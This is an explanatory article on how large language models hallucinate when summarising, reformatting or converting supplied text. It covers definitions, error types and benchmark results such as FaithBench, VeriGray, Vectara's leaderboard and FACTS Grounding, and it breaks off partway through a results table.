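# Hallucination in large language models when summarising, reformatting and converting text

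## What counts as a hallucination when the source text is in front of the model?

A large language model that summarises, reformats or converts a text sometimes writes things that the text contradicts or does not support. Researchers call such content a hallucination. Examples include an invented job title in a summary of a news article and a wrong price in a product record. These errors differ from the better-known mistakes of chatbots because the model was working from a report, web page or set of data that the user supplied, known as the source.

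### How a model "copies" a text

A language model is a neural network that continues text. In these tasks, the prompt contains the user's request and the source, and the model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The prompt influences each new token through self-attention, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as a mechanism by which each token weights and gathers information from the other tokens in the input. Training also influences each new token, because developers set the model's internal parameters by making it predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, and the parameters retain much of what that text contained.

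Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, write the probability of the next token as

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C, Q)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far, $C$ is the supplied passage and $Q$ is the request. Nothing in the expression marks a token as copied. If a user asks for a document back with only its headings changed, the model does not carry the old sentences across as a word processor does. It generates every word and digit again, and each one comes out right only because the source makes the right token very likely. Usually that is enough. But what the model absorbed in training also pulls on the choice, and the two can disagree: Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about the Paris Olympics of 2024, where ordinary generation favours "Tokyo".

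### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness means that the output agrees with the source, whether or not the source is true, while factuality means that it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, distinguishes faithfulness to the source from factual truth using a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This is true but unfaithful to the document. The faithful answer would have been Mars, even though it is false. In a more ordinary example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model writes 1998, which is the correct year but unfaithful to the source.

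Silent corrections should count as errors because they hide the source's mistakes from anyone archiving or auditing the document. The model's memory may also be less reliable than the source, and a model that replaces an old error with a remembered fact may equally replace this month's price with last year's. Still, 1998 is the more useful answer for a reader who only wants to know when Google began, and Bang and colleagues accept that whether accuracy or faithfulness to the source matters more depends on the application.

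Judging faithfulness requires only the source and the output, whereas judging factuality requires an authority outside both the model and the source. Bang and colleagues point out that such an authority can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition of hallucination changed as models went from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, and similarly describes the test for faithfulness as whether the response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use.

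### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The usual division of hallucinations into two kinds goes back to summarisation research that predates today's chatbots. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence introduction written by its journalist. Four summarisation systems each wrote a sentence about the same 500 articles, drawn at random from the test portion. Together with the journalists' own sentences, this made 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three trained annotators read every pair, marked any part of the summary that the article did not support, and labelled it as one of the two kinds.

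An *intrinsic* hallucination, in their scheme, misrepresents material from the article. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article described Khan only as a likely candidate for the job. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the reader could not infer from the article. Another model dated the same mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but was not in the article.

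Depending on the system, between 73.1% and 79.3% of summaries contained a hallucination, counting only cases where all three annotators marked the same word. Extrinsic hallucinations were much more common than intrinsic ones, appearing in 63.3% to 71.5% of each system's summaries, compared with 16.9% to 19.9%. The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check how many of the hallucinated summaries were true anyway. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure probably includes some disputed cases, because a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed that it was.

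These figures are useless as an estimate for present-day models, because the systems were tiny by current standards and the dataset was peculiar. Of the journalists' own sentences, 76.9% contained unsupported material, because the introduction to a news story often carries facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The systems had learned to summarise from sentences like these. Two details are still instructive. Only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences misrepresented what was in the article (an intrinsic hallucination), less than half the rate of the best system. One of the four systems, which had a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source, added the least material from outside the article but had the highest intrinsic rate, 19.9%.

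Later authors tightened the definitions. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), intrinsic content contradicts the source, while extrinsic content adds something that nobody can verify from it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If the source puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome, the hallucination is intrinsic. If a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, it is extrinsic. Under these definitions, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" arguably changes from intrinsic to extrinsic, because the article neither confirmed nor denied that Khan had once been mayor. Rates by type from 2020 and 2025 therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

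A second shift in usage causes more trouble. Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*, and *The Map of Misbelief* follows a similar line. This makes sense for questions with no document attached, where the model has only its training to rely on. It does not help someone checking a summary, who cannot search the training data. A statement may also be common in the training data and still be absent from the source, as was very likely the case with "2016". The older definition, which calls content extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it, is the workable one for judging fidelity to a supplied text. Researchers disagree about whether a true and helpful addition of this kind is a fault, and Maynez and colleagues themselves were willing to accept it.

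### What the task permits

*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* also points out that the same content can be a hallucination in one task and acceptable in another, depending on the expected scope of the output. When a model works on a supplied text, tasks differ mainly in how much of that text the user has agreed to lose.

A summary should leave out most of the source, and it may use entirely new wording as long as the source supports it. But a supported summary can still be a bad one. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report and is told only that it is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too". This answer contains an omission, meaning that it leaves out content the task required, but no hallucination.

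The standard is stricter for reformatting, such as turning notes into minutes or making a clumsy paragraph readable. The model may change the wording and order but not the facts, and it should leave no facts out unless the user asked for cuts.

Format conversion allows the least deviation from the source. The user wants the same content in a different notation, usually because a program will read it next, so the output should keep every value. A dropped item is an omission even if a human reader would never miss it. A value that is present but wrong, such as a price with two digits swapped, is a corruption.

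### One page, converted three ways

Here is a small invented product page in HTML, the language of web pages, to help illustrate conversion errors. HTML wraps text in tags that give each piece its role, such as `<h1>` for the main heading, `<p>` for a paragraph and `<li>` for a list item. The `<s>` tag marks text that no longer applies, and browsers draw a line through it.

```html
<article>
  <h1>Alder K2 electric kettle</h1>
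  <p>Capacity: 1.7 litres. Power: 2,200 watts.</p>
  <p>Price: <s>£49.00</s> <strong>£39.00</strong></p>
  <h2>Reviews</h2>
  <ul>
    <li>Priya, 5 out of 5: Boils fast and pours cleanly.</li>
    <li>Tom, 3 out of 5: Works well, but the lid is stiff.</li>
  </ul>
</article>
```

When a browser loads this page, it builds a Document Object Model (DOM) tree. Each element becomes a node, with its contents beneath it. The article has five nodes directly under it, and the last, the list, has one node for each review. Some of the page's information exists only in this structure. For example, £49.00 is marked as the old price only by the `<s>` node above it. Without the tags, the line reads "Price: £49.00 £39.00", and a reader has to guess which price is current.

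A correct summary of the page might run:

> The Alder K2 is a 1.7-litre electric kettle that now costs £39, down from £49. One reviewer gives it 5 out of 5 and praises how fast it boils; another gives it 3 and finds the lid stiff.

The summary leaves out the wattage and the reviewers' names, as a summary may. It doesn't mention a warranty because the page has no information about one. Reformatting the second line of the page, by contrast, could produce "This 2,200-watt kettle holds 1.7 litres", which changes the wording but keeps both figures.

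Markdown is a lighter notation than HTML. It is plain text in which punctuation stands in for tags: a hash sign opens a heading, a hyphen opens a list item, and double asterisks make text bold. Many versions of Markdown also use double tildes for crossed-out text. A correct Markdown version of the page is:

```markdown
# Alder K2 electric kettle

Capacity: 1.7 litres. Power: 2,200 watts.

Price: ~~£49.00~~ **£39.00**

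## Reviews

- Priya, 5 out of 5: Boils fast and pours cleanly.
- Tom, 3 out of 5: Works well, but the lid is stiff.
```

Not a word has changed. The tildes matter more than they look, since they now carry the fact that £49.00 is out of date.

JSON is a format for data that programs exchange. It pairs field names with values, and a value may be a piece of text, a number, a list, a nested group of further pairs, or `null`, which stands for no value. A developer who wants records of a uniform shape writes a schema, a formal description of the fields, their types and the values they may take. A schema for this shop could require `sale_price` to be a number and allow `warranty_months` to be either a whole number or `null`. A correct record would then be:

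```json
{
  "name": "Alder K2 electric kettle",
  "capacity_litres": 1.7,
  "power_watts": 2200,
  "currency": "£",
  "old_price": 49.00,
  "sale_price": 39.00,
  "reviews": [
    {"author": "Priya", "rating_out_of_5": 5,
     "text": "Boils fast and pours cleanly."},
    {"author": "Tom", "rating_out_of_5": 3,
     "text": "Works well, but the lid is stiff."}
  ],
  "warranty_months": null
}
```

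A summary can leave out the warranty, but the record's last field is reserved for it, and something must go there. If the model wrote 12, that would be an extrinsic hallucination, however common twelve-month warranties are. It would still satisfy the schema, which constrains the form of a value but doesn't check it against the source page.

### Why a memory test does not settle the matter

Many published hallucination figures come from tests in which the model answers factual questions without a source text. In those tests, the model has to retrieve a fact from its parameters, or decline to answer if it can't. When the prompt includes a source, the model has to keep to that text, even where it conflicts with the model's training.

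The term "hallucination rate" has different meanings in question answering and summarisation. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a question-answering benchmark by Declan Jackson and three colleagues, it is how often a model guesses incorrectly when it does not know the answer. The company behind the benchmark, Artificial Analysis, publishes results on its *All evaluations* page, where Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Neither figure involves a source document. In work on summaries, the hallucination rate is normally the share of summaries with unsupported content, so a 20% rate there is not comparable to a 20% rate on *AA-Omniscience*.

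Cheng and colleagues ran the same fifteen models through both kinds of test, so the results can be compared directly. In the grounding test, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must write a summary, a rewrite or an answer using only that document. A response passes if it addresses the request and every claim that needs support has it. The memory test consists of 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the models get no tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding, with 69.9%, but scored only 30.7% on memory. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on memory, with 57.1%, but second from the bottom on grounding, with 36.2%. Across all fifteen models, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.28, where 1 would mean an identical order.

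The sample is small, at fifteen models from 2025, and neither score measures hallucination alone. The grounding score counts evasive answers as failures along with unsupported ones, so o3's 36.2% does not mean that it hallucinated in the other 63.8% of its responses. Declining to answer lowers the memory score. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on memory, largely because it declined to answer about two thirds of the questions, but it scored 58.3% on grounding, ahead of o3 and GPT-4.1. The memory scores would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing a model to turn product pages into records.

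## What kinds of errors occur, and which of them are disputed?

A model can get the kettle page from the previous section wrong in many small ways. Each faulty output below contains one kind of error and is otherwise correct.

| Error | Faulty output | Kind | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented warranty | "It comes with a 12-month warranty." | Extrinsic | All three tasks |
| Old price given as current | `"sale_price": 49.00` | Intrinsic, corruption | All three tasks |
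| Review attributed to the seller | "The shop promises that it boils fast." | Extrinsic | All three tasks |
| Dropped qualification | "Tom, 3 out of 5: Works well." | Omission | Reformatting and conversion; a summary if it misleads |
| Two reviews merged | "Priya gives it 3 out of 5 and finds the lid stiff." | Intrinsic, corruption | All three tasks |
| Number rounded | `"capacity_litres": 2` | Intrinsic, corruption | Reformatting and conversion |
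| Wrong unit | `"power_watts": 2.2` | Intrinsic, corruption | All three tasks |
| Name silently corrected | "Adler K2 electric kettle" | Intrinsic, corruption | All three tasks, conversion most |
| Missing row | A review list without Tom | Omission | Reformatting and conversion |

The labels overlap: a wrong price in a JSON record is both an intrinsic hallucination and a corruption.

Inventions like the warranty account for the most hallucinated text. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model outputs with hallucinations marked by hand, separates "conflict" with the source from "baseless" information, which roughly matches intrinsic and extrinsic. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) gives the number of characters under each label. Baseless information makes up about 66% of the hallucinated text in summaries and 93% in answers to questions. Counting characters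 gives more weight to inventions, though, because a made-up sentence about a warranty runs to dozens of characters, while £49 differs from £39 by one digit.

The old price is harder to catch than the warranty because £49.00 is on the page. A program that searched the source for each extracted value would find it, but would not detect that the model had used it in the wrong role.

The misattributed review has a similar problem, since Priya did write that the kettle boils fast. The seller may well agree with her, so the page doesn't contradict the faulty sentence. That makes the error extrinsic, though Maynez and colleagues would probably have called it intrinsic, because they counted any misrepresentation of the source's material that way. A summary that states "the kettle boils fast" without attribution is harder to judge, because it turns an opinion into a fact. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*,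 Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) allow a summary to state the content of a reliable citation with confidence, but treat anonymous citations as uncertain and require the summary to convey that. A reviewer known only as Priya falls somewhere between a reliable source and an anonymous one.

If a model cuts "but the lid is stiff" from Tom's review, the remaining words are all his, but a shopper can no longer tell why he gave three stars. Other cuts produce a false statement. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of shortening "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat". Ding and colleagues instruct model judges to allow a summary sentence that makes a weaker or less certain claim than the document, but to count a stronger claim as fabricated.

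A model can merge details that are each correct in the source into a false statement. One passage in *FaithBench* mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrongly wrote that the song appears on the album.

How much rounding matters depends heavily on the task. A reader of a summary loses little if a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours", and Bao and colleagues class that change as merely questionable. In a JSON record, a reader cannot tell that a bare 2 was rounded from 1.7. Using the wrong unit is worse, because entering 2.2, the correct figure in kilowatts, in a field for watts understates the kettle's power a thousandfold.

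A model may mistake the product name "Alder" for a misspelling of the surname "Adler" and change it. Few readers of a summary would notice, but a program that looks up the product by name would find nothing. A missing row can also distort results even if every remaining value is correct. Without Tom's review, the average rating rises from 4 to 5. Some researchers call this a hallucination too: *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (2023) includes a "missing information hallucination" tag in its scheme for dialogue summaries. It makes more sense to keep omissions separate, because finding them requires a different check. Comparing each sentence of the output with the source won't reveal a fact that the output leaves out.

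### Errors of form and errors of content

A JSON record can also have errors in its structure. If the model leaves out a closing brace, most programs can't read the record. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) reports that models usually produced JSON that fitted the schema but often surrounded it with explanatory text or stray backticks, so the researchers' program read only the part between the braces. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, reports that some models with fewer than four billion parameters returned the schema itself instead of a filled-in record, and others wrapped correct values in the schema's metadata.

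These are errors of form, and a parser or validator catches most of them automatically. It misses errors of content, such as 49.00 in place of 39.00, because both are valid numbers. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema, doesn't prevent content errors either, and *ExtractBench* (2026) found that accuracy could fall when it was used. An almost empty record can also be valid. In *VAREX*, one model with 800 million parameters built the correct structure but left 52% of the fields empty.

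*LLMStructBench* (2026) and *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) score validity and accuracy separately. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a reference answer. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. In one of their examples, the text describes someone as a "country music artist" and the answer has "American country music artist". The extra word fits the schema and may be true, but the text doesn't support it.

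The gap between the two scores overstates how many values are false. "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", as do correct values in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 gets 86.9% on a softer score that gives credit for overlapping words. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, has its own model in the ranking, though this matters more for the order of the models than for the gap.

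*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* adds two checks to the syntax check: whether each value occurs in the source text, and whether the figures add up. In the kettle example, searching the page would catch the 12-month warranty, because the number 12 doesn't occur there. The search would miss the old price, but a rule that the sale price must be lower than the old price would catch it. None of these checks would reveal that Tom's review was missing.

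### FaithBench: questionable, benign and unwanted

Most people would accept the verdicts in the table above. Many real summaries are harder to judge, and Bao and colleagues built *FaithBench* partly to record where people disagree. Their annotators marked suspicious passages in each summary and gave each passage one of three labels:

- *Questionable*: the passage is not clearly a hallucination, and the answer may depend on whom one asks.
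- *Benign*: the passage is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome.
- *Unwanted*: the passage is clearly a hallucination and is not benign.

Bao and colleagues divide unwanted passages into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they use "extrinsic" more narrowly than most researchers do because they class additions that turn out to be true as benign. For example, they consider it benign to add "Joe" to a passage that mentions only "President Biden". They also consider it benign to describe a university's students as diverse when the passage only gives figures for minorities and international students.

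The summaries came from a public hallucination leaderboard run by the company Vectara, where several of the researchers work. The team chose ten models from eight families, generally the smallest model of each family's latest generation. They then looked for passages where five automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. From the top 115 passages, they removed those that were noisy or inconsistent, along with many about sport that the annotators lacked the vocabulary to judge. This left 75 passages and 750 summaries. Some of the passages were written to make models confuse two people or things.

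Most of the eleven annotators were experts in hallucination detection, and half had published on the subject at leading conferences. At least two annotated each summary, first alone and then in discussion, where they could keep their labels if they felt confident. The team measured agreement by computing Krippendorff's alpha on the most severe label each annotator gave a summary. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, 0.679 with "benign" as a third class, and 0.582 with "questionable" as the third class and benign summaries counted as consistent. Before the discussions, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, even among specialists.

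The ranking of the models depends on how one treats the disputed labels. The table shows the share of each model's 75 summaries that contained a hallucination under three increasingly strict definitions.

| Model | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
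| Mistral-7B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third among the ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but comes seventh if benign ones count too. In 21.3% of its summaries, the worst thing the annotators found was a benign hallucination. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the team deliberately picked difficult cases and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

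### VeriGray: out-dependent and ambiguous

Ding and colleagues object that "benign" and "questionable" depend on the annotator's taste. Their dataset, VeriGray, replaces these labels with conditions an annotator can test. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ outside knowledge about the world, and $s$ a summary sentence. Then $D \vDash s$ means the document implies the sentence, and $D \nvDash s$ means it doesn't.

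| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, with an equivalent in $D$ for every event, relation and state | 63% |
| Implicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, but without such equivalents | 13% |
| Out-dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $D$ and $E$ together imply $s$ | 8% |
| Fabricated | $D$ and $E$ together do not imply $s$, and $D$ does not contradict it | 11% |
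| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | under 1% |

The few remaining sentences contain no facts to check. Ding and colleagues illustrate "out-dependent" with an article that mentions the golfer Jack Nicklaus's green jackets. A summary that credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament is right, but readers can only confirm this from the article if they know that the winner gets a green jacket. For "ambiguous", they cite a summary in which a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move.

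Ding and colleagues took the documents from *FaithBench* but not the old labels. They dropped documents that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summaries, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. The resulting dataset has 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI annotated them. They searched the web if the document didn't directly support a sentence, and had to cite a reliable page to label the sentence out-dependent. To label a sentence unfaithful, they had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. A second annotator reviewed each label. Five language models then judged all the sentences not labelled out-dependent or ambiguous, and the annotators looked again wherever any model disagreed.

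About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29% for the small Qwen3-8B. But another 15% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, tied with DeepSeek-V3 for the highest share of any model. A strict reader, who accepts only what the document supports, could therefore fault up to 21% of GPT-5's sentences.

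The new labels also settle some cases that were unclear in *FaithBench*. One passage refers to the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary gives the year as 2014. All the *FaithBench* annotators judged this consistent, but Ding and colleagues call it out-dependent because the date has to come from outside the passage. They treat knowledge of the language as part of every document, so their scheme still needs a boundary between knowledge of the language and knowledge of the world. That boundary may vary by reader, since "green jacket" may be ordinary vocabulary to a golfer.

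Human labels also contain plain mistakes. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, combined six human-annotated datasets, including *FaithBench*, and examined 2,524 passages that annotators had marked but a detector based on GPT-5-mini had not flagged. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these to annotator error and classed the rest as overgeneralisations (14%), unsupported details (11%), misattributions (7%) and subjective language (3%). Huang and Lane call this breakdown approximate, and it relies on one OpenAI model's assessment of another's misses.

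*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had adjudicators decide the cases in which models and human annotators disagreed. The adjudicators mostly sided with the models, especially when a model had pointed to specific passages and explained its reasoning. The annotators may have missed subtle errors, or the detailed explanations may simply have been persuasive. The adjudicators also disagreed among themselves, partly because they defined hallucination differently.

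### The argument over correct additions

Suppose a summary of the kettle page says that the kettle holds about three pints. The page gives only litres, but 1.7 litres is almost exactly three British pints, and some British readers would find the conversion helpful. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set out the two ways of judging such a claim. For an answer $a$ made up of claims $c$, and a reference text $R$, an answer counts as a hallucination under the two criteria if

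$$\text{faithfulness:}\quad \exists c \in a:\ R \nvDash c$$

$$\text{factual correctness:}\quad \exists c \in a:\ R \vDash \neg c \ \text{ or }\ c \text{ is specific and false}$$

The three pints are an error if the text is judged by its faithfulness to the source, but not if it is judged by factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues found that judging question answering by faithfulness wrongly penalised correct elaborations, but they accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries.

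Defenders of correct additions can point out that good human writers make them too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models on five datasets. For the science news dataset, the prompt invited accessible explanations of technical terms. The human summaries of science news scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims against the source alone, because this check penalised the explanations that the prompt had invited. Their scores recovered once outside knowledge counted as evidence. For the other four datasets, the prompt forbade information from outside the source, and the human summaries had no such disadvantage.

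The case for strictness is that a reader who has only the summary can't tell a correct addition from an invented one. VeriGray's annotators had to search the web to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues also found that human writers more often add context on purpose, whereas models more often fabricate it. Even the three pints could mislead an American reader, because the kettle holds about 3.6 of the smaller US pints.

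In medical summaries, any claim the source doesn't support should count as an error, even if it is plausible. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, has its judge assess summaries against the note alone, without using clinical knowledge or plausible inference. If a note records that a patient received insulin, "the patient has diabetes" is a reasonable guess, but doctors also give insulin for dangerously high potassium. A later reader could mistake the guess for a diagnosis. The same strictness suits legal and audit summaries, whose readers need to know what the original document contains. An explainer for the general public, however, often needs correct background that the source doesn't include.

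Inferences are harder to classify, because they may need no outside facts. "Reviews are mixed" does not appear on the kettle page, but it fairly describes one rating of 5 and one of 3. *CogniBench* (2025) grades how faithful such statements are instead of sorting them into true and false, an approach based on how courts assess evidence. A summary needs some freedom to generalise like this, because much of its value comes from condensing details into a judgement.

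The stricter standards for reformatting and conversion allow few additions or inferences. If the kettle's schema had a `brand` field, a model might fill it with "Alder", a sensible reading of the product's name. But Alder could be a product line made by another company, and a program reading the record would treat the guess like a value copied from the page.

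## How often do summaries contain unsupported claims?

Two large public benchmarks measure how often recent models depart from a supplied text. When the software company Vectara launched the current version of its benchmark in November 2025, the best model hallucinated in about one summary in thirty, and several better-known models did so in more than one in ten. On the current version of Google DeepMind's benchmark, FACTS Grounding, the best of fifteen models passed just under three quarters of the tasks. These results differ too much for the benchmarks to be measuring the same thing, so much of this section is about what each one counts.

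### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Vectara gives each model several thousand articles, one at a time, with the same prompt. Under this prompt, the model must use only the passage, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. The summary must keep the original's tone, be no more than 20% of its length, and have no introduction. If the text is unreadable, irrelevant or too thin to summarise, the model should reply only "I am unable to summarize this text."

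The ban on inference is stricter than many readers would want. It could rule out "Reviews are mixed", even though that is a fair description of the kettle's two ratings.

A detector model called HHEM then scores how well the article supports each summary, from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. A summary with one invented date therefore counts as much as one that is wrong throughout, provided both fall below the threshold.

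Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length in words and its answer rate, which is the share of articles the model summarised instead of refusing. Vectara leaves refusals out when it calculates the hallucination rate.

Vectara sells HHEM, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both the detector and a product that corrects hallucinations. The company therefore benefits if people believe that hallucinations are common and that HHEM is the right way to measure them. It also keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test but prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement on the same texts.

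### The old articles and the new ones

The first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used about 1,000 short articles. By August 2025, the top models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1%, a difference of about five summaries, which could easily be due to chance. Vectara replaced the articles because the leading models' rates had become so close.

The new set has 7,731 articles on ten subjects, including law, medicine, finance and sport, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words). Vectara classes 3,792 as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a news article about the writer's panic attacks. Its high-complexity example comes from an electronic device's technical manual and explains how groups of numbered pins control how the device starts up. One group sets the order in which the device tries its start-up modes, another is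 reserved, and a third matters only in certain modes, so a summary that confuses two groups is wrong even if it reads smoothly.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A later section covers why they might do worse on this task.

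With this many articles, the gap between 3.3% and 13.6% is far too large to be chance, but it could partly reflect systematic errors in the detector. False alarms distort the lowest rates most. If HHEM wrongly flagged 2% of sound summaries, more than half of Flash-Lite's apparent hallucinations would not be real. A different judge can also give very different figures. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 12.52% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, far above the model's rate on Vectara's old articles.

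Rates are much higher on the new set than on the old one, but this doesn't mean that models got worse, because Vectara changed both the articles and the prompt. The models in the launch results are also about a year old, so their rates are a poor guide to any particular current model.

Vectara found that hallucination rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally rose with an article's length. Rates also varied by subject, in a broadly similar pattern across models. These effects are hard to separate because a technical manual, for example, may be long, complex and about technology.

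Part of the length effect may also come from the prompt. The 20% rule allows a summary of up to 100 words for a 500-word article and up to 4,000 words for a 20,000-word article. If models use some of that extra room, they make more claims and have more chances to get one wrong. The share of summaries with an unsupported claim would then rise even if models were as accurate per claim on long articles as on short ones.

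### Errors per claim and errors per summary

Suppose that each claim in a summary has the same chance $p$ of being unsupported, and that errors are independent of each other. A summary with $n$ claims then contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of claims are wrong, a ten-claim summary has about a 9.6% chance ($1 - 0.99^{10}$) of containing at least one error. The table gives the chance for other lengths and error rates.

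| Claims in the summary | 0.1% of claims wrong | 1% of claims wrong | 3% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 26.0% | 59.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 95.2% |

So a developer could truthfully advertise a model as 99% accurate while about a quarter of its thirty-claim summaries contained an error.

Errors are probably not independent, because a model that mistakes one person for another may get several claims wrong in the same summary. If 100 summaries contain ten claims each and 1% of the claims are wrong, there are ten wrong claims. The share of faulty summaries is 10% if each wrong claim falls in a different summary, and 1% if they all fall in the same one. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the upper limit of 10%.

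The same formula can estimate the share of claims that are unsupported from the share of summaries that contain at least one. Vectara doesn't count claims, but if every summary had ten, Flash-Lite's rate of 3.3% of summaries would mean that about 0.3% of its claims were unsupported, and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% would mean about 1.5%.

In the VeriGray dataset described in the previous section, Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document. Summaries in the dataset average five sentences, so if errors were independent, about 27% of GPT-5's summaries would contain at least one such sentence. Many of the documents were ones that Bao and colleagues had picked for being difficult, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary articles.

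The rate per summary is more useful to someone who will forward a whole summary without checking it. The rate per claim is a fairer way to compare two models that write at different lengths.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, the grounding test compared earlier with memory tests, has 1,719 tasks. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*) hired people to find documents on the web and write requests about them. The researchers then removed requests that called for creative writing, mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge, along with PDFs that text-recognition software had made unreadable. The remaining documents average 2,500 tokens.

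Only some of the requests in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) are for summaries. Finding facts accounts for 31.6% of them, and finding and summarising information for 29.7%. Smaller shares are for explanations, comparisons, lists of pros and cons, or summaries in particular formats, and some requests involve rewriting. One user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for window cleaners. Another asks for the outcomes of a French hospital's study of pregnancy in women over 40, covering three kinds of complications. Medical documents make up 29.0% of the set and legal ones 22.3%, and the rest cover technology, finance and retail.

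Language models judge first whether each response addresses the request, then whether the document supports it. In the original version, the prompt that worked best for two of the three judges had them label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support. In the prompt's example, the source says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. A response of any length fails if it contains one unsupported or contradictory claim.

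Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) introduced the current version in December 2025. This version has the same tasks as the original but newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different judging prompt. A model's score is the percentage of its responses that each judge accepts, averaged across the two judges. Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, runs the tests and holds the private half of the tasks. The table shows ten of the fifteen models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

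| Model | Responses passed | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
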